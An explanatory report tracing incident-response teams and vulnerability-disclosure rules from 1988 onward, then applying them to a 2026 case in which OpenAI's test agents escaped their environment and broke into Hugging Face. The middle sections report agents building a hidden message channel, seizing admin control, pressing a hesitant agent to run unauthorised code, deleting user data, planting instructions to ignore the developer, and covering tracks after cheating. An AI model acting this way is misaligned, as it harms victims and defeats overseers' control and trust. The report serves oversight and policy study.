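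Some of CERT/CC's staff had no experience of computer security. Mark Zajicek, who had studied electrical engineering and bioengineering, answered the phone, wrote down the problem and passed it to someone with the right technical knowledge. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, saw how this worked, decided she could do it too, and joined. She later became a leader in helping other teams start. The arrangement was sensible because the failure in November had mostly been one of communication. Many of the necessary experts existed, but a system manager at Los Alamos didn't know how to find them. Edward DeHart (1989) told Unix users that CERT/CC's mission was to "supplement existing mechanisms" by which informally organised experts dealt with emergencies.

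CERT/CC could recommend action but could not compel a vendor to write a patch or a site to install one. GAO found that several vendors had not supplied patches for the worm's two software holes more than a month after the attack. GAO considered a voluntary centre insufficient and wanted an interagency group to set security policy for the whole internet. The Defense Department saw CERT/CC as a prototype for a national centre under the NSA and NIST. Instead, separate teams multiplied, each serving its own users. National Academies Press' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* describes several with 24-hour service, and the Department of Energy began setting one up in February 1989.

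### From one team to a forum

A group like this is now called a computer security incident response team, or CSIRT. CERT/CC's charter was written in the expectation that other networks would want their own teams, and 79 people registered for CERT/CC's first workshop on the subject in the summer of 1989. A few months later another worm, called WANK (Worms Against Nuclear Killers), infected machines around the world on DECnet, a different kind of network. Computer scientists at several sites analysed it separately, and each made small errors that kept them from realising they were all studying the same worm. Responders later said they could have moved faster with a way to share information among people they trusted.

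In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed the "CERT System". Nine of the eleven were US government agencies. The name suggested an organisation centred on Pittsburgh, so in 1992 the members changed it to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. NIST served as its secretariat, according to an early FIRST press package.

Members could not know every applicant personally, so FIRST adopted admission rules. An existing member had to nominate the new team, and at least two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve it. The applicant had to state whom it served, whom to contact, what its policies were and how it could communicate securely. Admission still depended mostly on personal recommendation. The German academic team, for example, got in after Barbara Fraser of CERT/CC vouched for it.

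FIRST had 21 teams when NIST announced it in March 1993, five of them European and the rest American. By September 1996 it had 59 members, of which 42 were American, 13 European, two Australian, one Israeli and one Mexican. Japanese and Korean teams joined in 1998, the first South American teams in 2002 and the first African teams in 2010. Governments and universities had started FIRST, but by 1996 companies were the largest sector, with 39 percent of the membership. This worried some members, because competing firms might not want to share what they knew, and contracts with customers might forbid it.

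Many of the new teams started because of a particular intrusion. In 1992, for example, intruders working from three universities in Brisbane attacked American and European sites. NASA helped to pay for Australia's network connection, so the universities feared losing research money if they couldn't stop the attacks. AusCERT's *Forming an Incident Response Team* (1995) recounts that the universities asked the Australian government to fund a team, were refused, and started one anyway on 8 March 1993. CERT/CC gave the new team a great deal of help, but the two teams had to agree on basic conventions, such as whether 1/8/94 meant January or August.

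### Why personal trust did not scale

A task force on the future of FIRST warned in 1997 that maintaining trust would be "a major challenge" in a larger and more open organisation. One response was to write standards, which Fraser and others had begun discussing at an internet engineering meeting in July 1994. Almost four years later, in June 1998, their working group published RFC 2350. It sets out what a response team should tell the public and other teams: whom it serves, under what authority, which incidents it handles, and how to reach it securely. CERT/CC published a handbook that December.

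The Melissa virus tested these arrangements on 26 March 1999. It spread around the world faster than any previous virus. CERT/CC took calls from countries including Sweden, Singapore and Qatar, and many other teams republished its advisory. But when FIRST asked its members how badly the virus had hit them, collecting and combining their answers took almost four days. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who had helped found the German team, recalled that "most of the global map was blank".

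Slayton and Clarke argue that a standard describes how a team should behave but doesn't assure outsiders that a particular team follows it. Someone has to check, and the other teams have to trust whoever checks. Europe tried two solutions to this problem.

The first was a central office, EuroCERT, which ran as a pilot from 1997 with money from TERENA, the association of European research networks. Some national teams thought it too "top-down" and saw it as a competitor. Teams also disagreed over whether it should only pass on messages or also work on incidents. Its funding was about to end when its main operator took a job at Cisco in September 1999, and it closed. About a week later, representatives of the teams met in Amsterdam and decided that their needs were too different for a permanent centre.

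They did agree that they needed a way to vouch for newcomers. Kossakowski and Don Stikvoort, a founder of the Dutch academic team, designed a service called Trusted Introducer, which began in September 2000. A team could be "listed", meaning others acknowledged it as genuine. It could also pay to be "accredited" after the service checked it against agreed good practice. By the end of 2001 there were 55 listed teams and eight accredited ones, and by 2006 there were 92 listed and 48 accredited.

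Trusted Introducer lasted where EuroCERT had failed, probably because it left each team's own work alone. It still relied on personal trust, since teams accepted the checks partly because they knew the people doing them. The two men's companies submitted the only bid to run it, won every later competition, and were still running it in 2020. Stikvoort called the scheme "a boundary condition for trust" and said that trust building happens at a personal level. Personal contact mattered in training too. When the organisers of a European course shortened it to two days to suit employers, participants asked for more time to get to know one another, so the organisers added a social event on the Friday night.

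In 2003, 15 teams from 12 Asian and Pacific economies set up their own body, APCERT. It did not charge for accreditation, because some members had far less money than others, and it helped translate during incidents. In 2004 Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams held a joint exercise, even though nationalist hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese systems. By 2006 the exercise included 15 teams from 13 economies.

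Encryption did spread worldwide. A program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) let teams keep messages confidential and verify who had sent them, even if they had never met. By 1998 every applicant to FIRST had to supply a PGP key. This largely solved the problem that MIT had faced on the telephone ten years before, at least for messages between teams. A standard format for exchanging incident data was much less successful. It had so many options that two teams first had to agree in detail on how to use it.

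Slayton and Clarke base this account on documents and interviews with 17 early leaders, including the founders of several of the schemes. These sources are good evidence of how the schemes began, but weaker evidence about the teams that stayed outside them, which may have done so more because of money or language than a lack of trust. In September 2000 the chair of the European group, who was from Slovenia, said that central and eastern Europe had almost no response teams, and the networks there were often short of funds.

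### Was CERT/CC too slow and secretive?

In the early 1990s, many system administrators complained that CERT/CC collected vulnerability reports but usually published nothing until the vendor had a patch. This practice contributed to a long dispute over rules for publishing flaws. European teams complained that the time difference made CERT/CC's coordination from Pittsburgh inadequate.

The main argument for holding back was that a public warning also reaches attackers. Something like this happened within weeks of the Morris worm. Berkeley had sent out a patch for a hole in a file-transfer program in October 1988, but other Unix vendors had not. In November and December intruders used the hole to enter Lawrence Livermore, which was waiting for another vendor's patch, and the Mitre Corporation, which had patched many of its machines but missed one. Publication may have helped the intruders,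 but Livermore was also exposed because its vendor had been slow, and a more prominent public warning might have made the vendor act faster. One major vendor told GAO that a single fix could require about 12 different patches, and that distributing it to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars.

Experts outside government also kept some secrets. The MIT and Berkeley teams published how the worm worked but withheld their reconstruction of its code, because anyone could have added a destructive line or two and released it again. The National Computer Security Center handled secrecy more clumsily. When a researcher at Purdue University posted a much less dangerous version of the code, which any infected site could have produced, officials pressed the university until it deleted the file.

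Understaffing surely caused some of the slowness. AusCERT found that response teams had little in common except being "under-funded, under-staffed, and overworked". In its experience, one full-time technician could comfortably take on one new incident a day while keeping 20 others open, and a team needed at least three full-time staff to be on call around the clock. The Software Engineering Institute testified in 1996 that its team had handled more than 7,600 cases, or about a thousand a year. By AusCERT's measure, that caseload would occupy about four technicians, not counting the work of writing advisories and helping new teams start.

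### The three dates

In the early years of the internet, a site under attack had nobody to call and no reliable way to warn others. People had reported break-ins since at least 1973, but the lack of an organised response only became publicly known in November 1988, when the Morris worm made it obvious. A workable remedy existed by December 1988, when CERT/CC opened. When it came into general use depends on the region. Around 2003 is a reasonable date for North America, Europe and the richer parts of Asia and the Pacific, which by then had response teams and regional bodies to connect them. For the world as a whole, the date can't be earlier than 2010, when the first African teams joined FIRST.

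Setting up the first response centre took about a month, but it took 15 to 22 years for the model to spread. The first centre could start quickly because it required no change to anyone's computer. DARPA already had the money, the experts were willing, and a few people could begin by answering a phone. Spreading the model took longer because it required funds in each country and trust between teams, and CERT/CC could not secure the funds or build the trust for them.

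Warnings were also still slow after almost every place had a response team. In May 2000, after the ILOVEYOU virus had spread by email, a GAO director told the US Senate that alerts and coordination still needed to improve (Brock, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2000). Eugene Spafford of Purdue had run the mailing list that connected the experts during the worm. In CERIAS's *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), he wrote that some organisations still refuse to disclose break-ins, and that the information others share is often incomplete or late.

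## Who responds when an AI agent causes an incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each company was soon investigating its own part of the event, but nobody was responsible for comparing their findings. They realized the two were connected on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, because OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had collected. Responding to an agent incident is still mostly left to the affected companies and the firms they hire. The EU and two US states have passed reporting laws, but most did not cover this incident.

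### How the companies found each other

OpenAI's August technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July, a Saturday to a Monday. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise, and a combination of such warnings revealed the break-in. It has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had caused some delay.

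Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) adds that the company went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face did not mention calling a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a kind of team that spread after 1988. It could tell that the attacker was a system of AI agents, but not which model they ran on or who operated them.

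The investigators first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial language models that run on the developers' computers. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The company now advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

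On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, and its responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

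Willison (2026) reconstructed these events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. He puts OpenAI's first enquiry on 16 July, a day earlier than the company does in its report. In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on its own systems, but the link to Hugging Face depended on the victim having noticed the intrusion, kept good records and answered OpenAI's message.

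### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

OpenAI had at least three earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff on call traced an alert from a monitoring tool to a security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents caused an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

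The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not realise that the agents had built themselves a message channel, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Others in the company had seen the channel weeks before. An OpenAI staff member told Booth that the company did not by default monitor the system where it tested models, although it carefully monitored agents doing internal work elsewhere.

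During the 1988 worm, institutions failed to share what they knew with each other. Teams at OpenAI had the same problem, probably because some staff saw the agents' behaviour as a security problem and others saw it as a research problem. The company is now adding rules to its response plan that specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a test or isolate a system.

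### Who investigated, and what they published

OpenAI led the investigation of its own agents. It retained outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, and it asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to assess the models' behaviour. These reviewers worked from what OpenAI gave them. Senator Josh Hawley complained that they had "limited visibility" into the circumstances of the attack and its aftermath (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

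Public authorities came in later, mainly to establish responsibility:

- The FBI declined to comment two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*
- Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to learn whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law, as Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, reported.
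- In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).
- In September, Hawley opened a Senate inquiry and demanded internal communications by 1 October.
- A lawsuit later that month asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI called it without merit, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

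These bodies have legal powers that CERT/CC never had, but a victim can't call any of them for help during a break-in. It is also unclear what crime, if any, took place. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence is knowingly hacking a website. Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

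Hugging Face published a detailed account faster than OpenAI did. It released a 23-page reconstruction 11 days after its first notice, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with the seven bullet points that OpenAI had added to its own announcement. OpenAI's full report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the company admitted involvement, and METR and Redwood Research published their own reports the same day.

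Both companies corrected their early accounts. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face revised the length of the attack, its description of the datasets and its account of third parties' roles. OpenAI first described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release" and a week later as a research prototype it had never meant to release. Early reports of break-ins contain mistakes like these, so a reporting scheme has to accept provisional answers and let companies amend them.

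### Was this another Morris worm?

Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA, compared the July incident with the worm of 1988. Both began as tests or experiments whose makers intended no attack, and both spread partly through weak or carelessly exposed credentials. Both also drew attention to a danger that specialists had discussed for years. OpenAI itself called the July incident a "warning shot".

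The worm reached machines across the internet, while OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of servers at one company and used four accounts on four other services. The worm was also impossible to hide, because experts at many sites could examine their own copies. By contrast, almost everything outsiders know about the July incident comes from the two companies involved and reviewers OpenAI gave access to.

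Some security experts think the early accounts exaggerated what the agents could do. OpenAI had called the test environment "highly isolated", but Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor for OpenAI, told Booth that it was not truly sealed off because the company had let the models connect to a service for downloading software. Hutchins thought the announcement was more publicity than admission of fault. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that many experts believe basic security controls could have prevented many such incidents. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards for the test. When it later ran a similar test with the instructions and software that surround its public product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of up to 100 or more.

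Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* rejects attempts to play the incident down and points out that it was the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack by themselves. Both sides have a point, because the agents were skilled enough to find and use previously unknown flaws at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but better isolation would probably still have kept them in. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, accepted both explanations when he told Fried and Sabin that models had improved faster than the company expected and that it also had things to fix internally.

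### What the 1988 meeting asked for

The main requests from the meeting's participants were a coordination centre, one place for reports, a response team, verified patches and a single press contact. Ordinary computer security now has most of these, but coverage is more mixed for incidents that AI agents cause.

A victim can call the police, a CSIRT or a forensic firm, as after any break-in, but it has no obvious place to ask whose agents are attacking it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face first as a worried customer and then about some credentials. A smaller victim without that relationship might have waited much longer for an answer. A coordination group for AI developers and essential services, formed in July 2026, might take on part of this work.

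Several public databases collect AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They rely heavily on public material. For example, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that an agent deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, and its explanation of why this counts as an incident is AI-generated text based on a news article. Such entries help people count incidents and spot trends, but an investigator would need the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, which companies rarely publish.

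The response teams in July belonged to OpenAI and Hugging Face or worked for them on contract. Both companies could afford such teams, but a small business or a volunteer project usually can't.

Fixes for ordinary software worked well. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's software that OpenAI's agents had used, and the two companies later tested patches together. A model's behaviour is harder to fix. OpenAI shut down the family of research models, restricted access to the files that contain them, and on 29 July found one more version still running. It could withdraw the models because it had never released them, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

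Public information about an incident still comes mainly from the company whose agents caused the harm. The experts at MIT and Berkeley who explained the Morris worm to the press in 1988 had no stake in defending it.

### Which reports does the law require?

The arrangements differ mainly in whom they bind and how much harm they require before anyone has to report.

| Arrangement | Status | Did it cover the July incident? |
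|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Binding on providers of high-risk systems | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice for general-purpose models | The duty is binding; signing the code is voluntary | Possibly |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on large developers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed, with a similar threshold | No |
| OpenAI's misalignment reporting framework | Voluntary | It came afterwards |
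| Public incident databases | Voluntary | They can list it, but cannot demand evidence |
| US task force | Talks on reporting | No |
| Coordination group for developers and essential services | Voluntary | No duty to report |
| SAFE exchange | Proposed | No |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents. According to Booth, they apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. California's statute, SB 53, also counts a loss of control that kills or injures anyone, but nobody was hurt in July. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker final text. A high threshold spares companies paperwork over trivial errors,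 but it also means the authorities hear about an incident only when it is already close to a disaster.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to report serious incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU has postponed the main requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The paper also points out that the duty begins only when certain kinds of harm occur. If an attacker hijacks an agent and the company notices before any such harm, Article 73 does not require a report. Near misses therefore stay private, although others could learn from them before serious harm occurs.

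The most relevant European rule is probably Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. OpenAI has signed a voluntary code of practice that spells out how developers can comply. The code gives signatories five days to send the EU's AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. One of the two models in the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a public product, so the duty may have applied. Such reports go to the regulator, not the public.

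Other incidents do not fit the code well. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, who reconstructed deleted pages from a wiki's edit history, reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, a long-dormant German site for software developers. The code has deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but this incident was not clearly either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The article also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

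Eleven days later OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six new cases. Any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI will report cases that need no investigation within six business days and those that need a small one within 12. Complex cases, generally those that involve other organisations, will take longer. The July break-in would have fallen into this slowest group, even though outsiders need to hear about such cases most urgently.

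Unlike the laws, the framework also covers behaviour that has not hurt anyone. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides what to publish, and staff who disagree can appeal only to the company's own senior leaders. Chen told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards. So neither the US task force's talks nor the other American efforts had produced such standards by mid-September.

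Companies also need legal protection to exchange evidence. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server, with one another or with the government. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for less than three months. A company can share such signs without this protection, but it has more reason to consult its lawyers first, which takes time during an attack. The act was written for threats from attackers, so it does not clearly protect a developer that explains why its own model misbehaved.

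### What must a report on an agent contain?

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and companies to list what investigators need after someone attacks an AI agent. They found no standard for reporting security incidents involving agents. Of the three dates this report uses to compare cases, only the first, when the problem was publicly known, is clear. The lack of a standard was known by 2025, when other researchers proposed a way to analyse non-security incidents involving agents. The list is a preliminary remedy from September 2026, and nothing like it is in general use.

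An ordinary breach report describes the flaw, the machines it affected and what the attacker did. For a simple AI system, it may be enough to add one input and the output it produced. An agent reaches a harmful action through many steps, each of which can look reasonable alone. Investigators therefore need the whole sequence, including the messages, the model's written reasoning, everything in its context and the actions it took. They also need to know how much freedom the agent had at each step, which may differ from what its permissions suggest. A person may approve every action of an agent that is allowed to act alone, or an agent that is supposed to get approval may act without it.

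The report should record what the agent read from its memory and what it wrote there. Agents on long tasks write summaries of their work so that they can continue later. In one of the six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September, an unreleased model had put instructions to itself into such summaries, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. An investigator who saw only the model's later actions would not know where the instructions came from. The same applies when an outsider plants the text by prompt injection, so the report also has to give the origin of any outside material.

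Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish between the tools an agent could use and those it did use. A report should list the tool calls in order, with the details the agent supplied and the identity it used for each. An agent that deletes a file with its user's permissions raises different questions from one that does so from its own account. People also need to be able to interpret the record. A log may show where on a web page the agent clicked without showing that it pressed the "approve" button.

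Delegation makes it harder to establish who started an action. A person may give a task to one agent, which passes part of it to another. During the July incident, one agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Investigators could not reconstruct that exchange from the agents' separate logs unless they could match them. Harm can also come from how agents interact even when each one works as designed, leaving no single faulty component to report.

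### Why six months of logs may be too short

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and companies to retain them for at least six months. It does not explicitly require the logs to include tool calls, memory or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the six months may also run out before anyone recognises an attack that builds up gradually.

Suppose that in January an attacker emails an agent false bank details for a supplier, and the agent saves them. They have no effect until August, when the user asks the agent to pay that supplier. If the company deletes its logs after six months, it will have a record of the payment but not of the email that caused it.

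OpenAI's disclosures show that discovery can take longer than six months. The earliest of its six cases happened in October 2025, according to Fried and Sabin, and the company published it 11 months later. After the July incident, OpenAI searched records of millions of past model runs for similar behaviour. A company that kept records only for the legal minimum period could not have looked back nearly as far, although the EU's logging rule probably did not apply to these internal runs.

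Longer and fuller logs take up more storage, and they contain private messages, passwords and trade secrets that a company may need to delete to comply with European privacy law or protect its own interests. Pustozerova and colleagues also point out that an attacker could provoke an incident just to make a company reveal confidential information in its report. They propose separating the evidence a company keeps from the smaller part it publishes, and using broad categories instead of free text in public reports.

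The agent also must not have access to the logs, because it may alter them. Fried and Sabin report that some of OpenAI's models left instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating.

Even perfect logs are of little use to others if companies are afraid to share them. European aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes the names of the people involved, and protects people who report from punishment for honest mistakes. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach for Article 73. AI developers have no such protection now, and any company deciding whether to report an incident can see that OpenAI's disclosure was followed by a subpoena, a Senate inquiry and a lawsuit.

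## How did the reporting of software flaws come to have rules?

AI companies that disclose an incident now risk a subpoena or a lawsuit. People who reported flaws in ordinary software had a similar problem in the 1990s, when makers often ignored them and occasionally threatened to sue. It took about 20 years to settle what someone who finds a flaw should do. Most large software makers now accept coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and the public once there is a fix or a deadline passes. They probably accepted it largely because some finders were already practising full disclosure, publishing every detail immediately, even without a fix.

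### Who is at risk, and for how long?

The person who finds a vulnerability may want credit, payment or simply a repaired system. The software's maker wants time and secrecy, because patches cost money and publicized flaws are embarrassing. Users' interests conflict with each other. An administrator who can switch off the faulty program wants to know about the flaw immediately, while someone who can only wait for a patch wants attackers to learn of it as late as possible.

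A flaw from 1996 shows how the choice of disclosure rule changes where the risk falls. It let an attacker impersonate one of Berkeley Unix's trusted hosts, which other machines recognised by network address. The attacker could specify a packet's route, and replies would travel back the same way, so the attacker would receive them despite using another machine's address. TCP Wrappers, a program that administrators installed for protection, removed the route before the login programs could check it, so those programs could not refuse the connection. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) recalls working this out and emailing Wietse Venema, who wrote TCP Wrappers, around August 1996. Posts on open mailing lists described the attack about half a year later, and a security company published an advisory in February 1997.

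Suppose that Provos found the flaw on 15 August and that a patch would have taken 60 days under any rule, making it ready on 14 October. The exact day in February is also an assumption.

| Rule | Flaw becomes public | Days when only its finders know | Days when everyone knows and there is no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy until February | 15 February 1997 | 184 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 15 August 1996 | 0 | 60 |
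| Coordinated, 45-day deadline | 29 September 1996 | 45 | 15 |
| Coordinated, 90-day deadline | 14 October 1996, with the patch | 60 | 0 |

Secrecy leaves users defenceless for six months if a criminal has found the same flaw, even though it looks safe in the last column. From October they could install the patch, but nobody would have told them why it was urgent. Full disclosure lets a well-informed administrator block such packets or turn off the login programs on the first day. It is worst for people who don't read security mailing lists.

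The table's most questionable assumption is that the patch always takes 60 days, since the main argument for publishing a flaw is that it makes the maker fix it faster. The table also stops when the patch comes out, although many machines stay vulnerable for months afterwards.

### From closed lists to Bugtraq

Around 1990, CERT/CC usually waited for a patch before publishing a flaw, so administrators who wanted to know sooner had to join a closed mailing list. The best known was Zardoz, which Neil Gorsuch started in 1989 and opened only to people he had vetted. Hackers broke into members' machines to copy its archive, so secrecy kept the information from ordinary administrators more effectively than from determined intruders.

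In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list that anyone could join. Members posted full descriptions of flaws, often with exploit code, a working program that uses the flaw. Administrators could run the code to check whether their machines were vulnerable, and vendors could no longer dismiss the problem as theoretical, but attackers could run the code too.

Many of the people who posted were hackers with no qualifications or employer to vouch for them. In *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), Goerzen and Coleman trace how such people became employable security experts during the 1990s. They argue that hackers did this partly by negotiating the practice of full disclosure and partly by changing how the public saw them. The Berkman Klein Center's *Security by Spectacle*, a summary of a talk on the same research, adds that a select group cultivated journalists and popularised new terms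 such as "gray hat", for a hacker somewhere between a criminal and a respectable "white hat" researcher.

The L0pht, a group in Boston, followed this path. In 1997 it released a program that recovered Windows passwords, which made it hard to deny that Microsoft stored them insecurely. In May 1998 seven of its members testified before a US Senate committee under their hacker names and said they could make the internet unusable in 30 minutes. The group merged into a security company in January 2000.

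Goerzen and Coleman's history credits hackers with shaming vendors into patching, helping to write rules for disclosure and developing bounty programmes. Adam Shostack, who was present for much of this, wrote in *Wearing Many Hats*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that the two had done a great job of capturing it. Their account may be somewhat too favourable to disclosure, because people who built careers on it are probably easier for historians to find than people who used Bugtraq to break into computers.

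Some researchers still faced legal threats after their work became respectable. In July 2002, Hewlett-Packard threatened a group of researchers with legal action under copyright law after one of them published exploit code for a flaw in its Unix system. The company backed down within days.

### One name for each flaw

In the late 1990s, vendors, response teams and makers of scanning tools each gave flaws their own names, so an administrator with two warnings couldn't easily tell whether they were about the same flaw. In January 1999, David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, proposed a common list. MITRE published the first version that September, with 321 entries. The list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly known vulnerability one identifier.

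CVE succeeded because it required very little of its users. It has no rule about when a finder should publish, so vendors and researchers who disagreed about disclosure could still use the same identifier for a flaw. As the list grew, MITRE let other organisations, including software makers, assign identifiers for flaws in their own area.

### Deadlines, and Microsoft's objection

CERT/CC announced the first widely known disclosure deadline in October 2000. It would publish a vulnerability 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It could publish earlier if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the fix required changing an established standard. The same year, a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave vendors five working days to respond to a report before the finder was free to publish. Both policies gave vendors notice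 that ignoring a report would not keep the flaw secret.

Microsoft attacked full disclosure a year later. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed the company's security response centre, published an essay calling for an end to "information anarchy". Several worms had spread that year, including Code Red and Nimda. Culp argued that researchers had made them possible by publishing exploit code and step-by-step instructions for the flaws the worms used. He wanted researchers to keep reporting flaws and warning users, but to leave out the code and instructions.

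Some evidence supports this narrower point. Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* cites earlier research by Browne and colleagues, who found relatively few intrusions while only a description of a flaw was available, and a dramatic rise once someone released a tool. But Microsoft had released its patch for the Code Red flaw on 18 June 2001, more than three weeks before the worm appeared. The infected machines belonged to operators who hadn't installed it, some of whom didn't know they were running the vulnerable program. Publishing less detail might have delayed the worm's author, but those machines would have stayed vulnerable until their operators installed the patch.

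The two sides moved closer over the next decade. In February 2002 Christey and Chris Wysopal, formerly of the L0pht, proposed a disclosure process to the body that sets internet standards. They withdrew it after members objected that disclosure was outside the body's scope. Critics disliked the usual term, "responsible disclosure", because it implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. In 2010 Microsoft itself switched to "coordinated disclosure".

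### Bounties and the 90-day deadline

Payment gave finders another reason to go to the maker first. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its browser in October 1995, but few companies copied it for years. Security firms began buying flaws from finders in 2002, mostly to protect their own customers before a patch came out. In 2006, *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, reported that several organisations were buying flaws and that a black market was emerging. Makers that paid nothing had to compete with these buyers. Mozilla started paying for flaws in its browser in 2004, Google followed in 2010, and Microsoft started its first regular programme in 2013.

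A maker may also pay a bounty only if the finder agrees not to publish, so deadlines are still useful for finders who don't need the money. In July 2014 Google announced Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products. It gave every maker 90 days to fix a flaw. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, even though Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk, and a month later Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers with a patch on the way. In 2021 it also began to hold back technical details for 30 days after a timely patch, so that users had time to install the patch.

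The need for a rule was publicly known by 1993, when administrators unhappy with CERT/CC's silence began to publish flaws on Bugtraq. A workable remedy came in October 2000 with the 45-day deadline. For large software makers, 2014 is a reasonable date for general use, because Project Zero began and an international standard on disclosure came out that year, and most of the biggest companies were already paying for reports. The remedy therefore took seven years to find and another 14 to spread among large software makers. Smaller organisations are still catching up. In July 2026 US agencies and partners from Japan, Britain and the Netherlands issued guidance on how to set up a disclosure programme, according to *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026).

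### Does publication make vendors patch faster?

For a long time people argued from anecdotes about whether embarrassment pushed vendors to produce more secure software. Rescorla wrote in 2004 that there was no good empirical evidence that it did, and some anecdotal evidence that it didn't.

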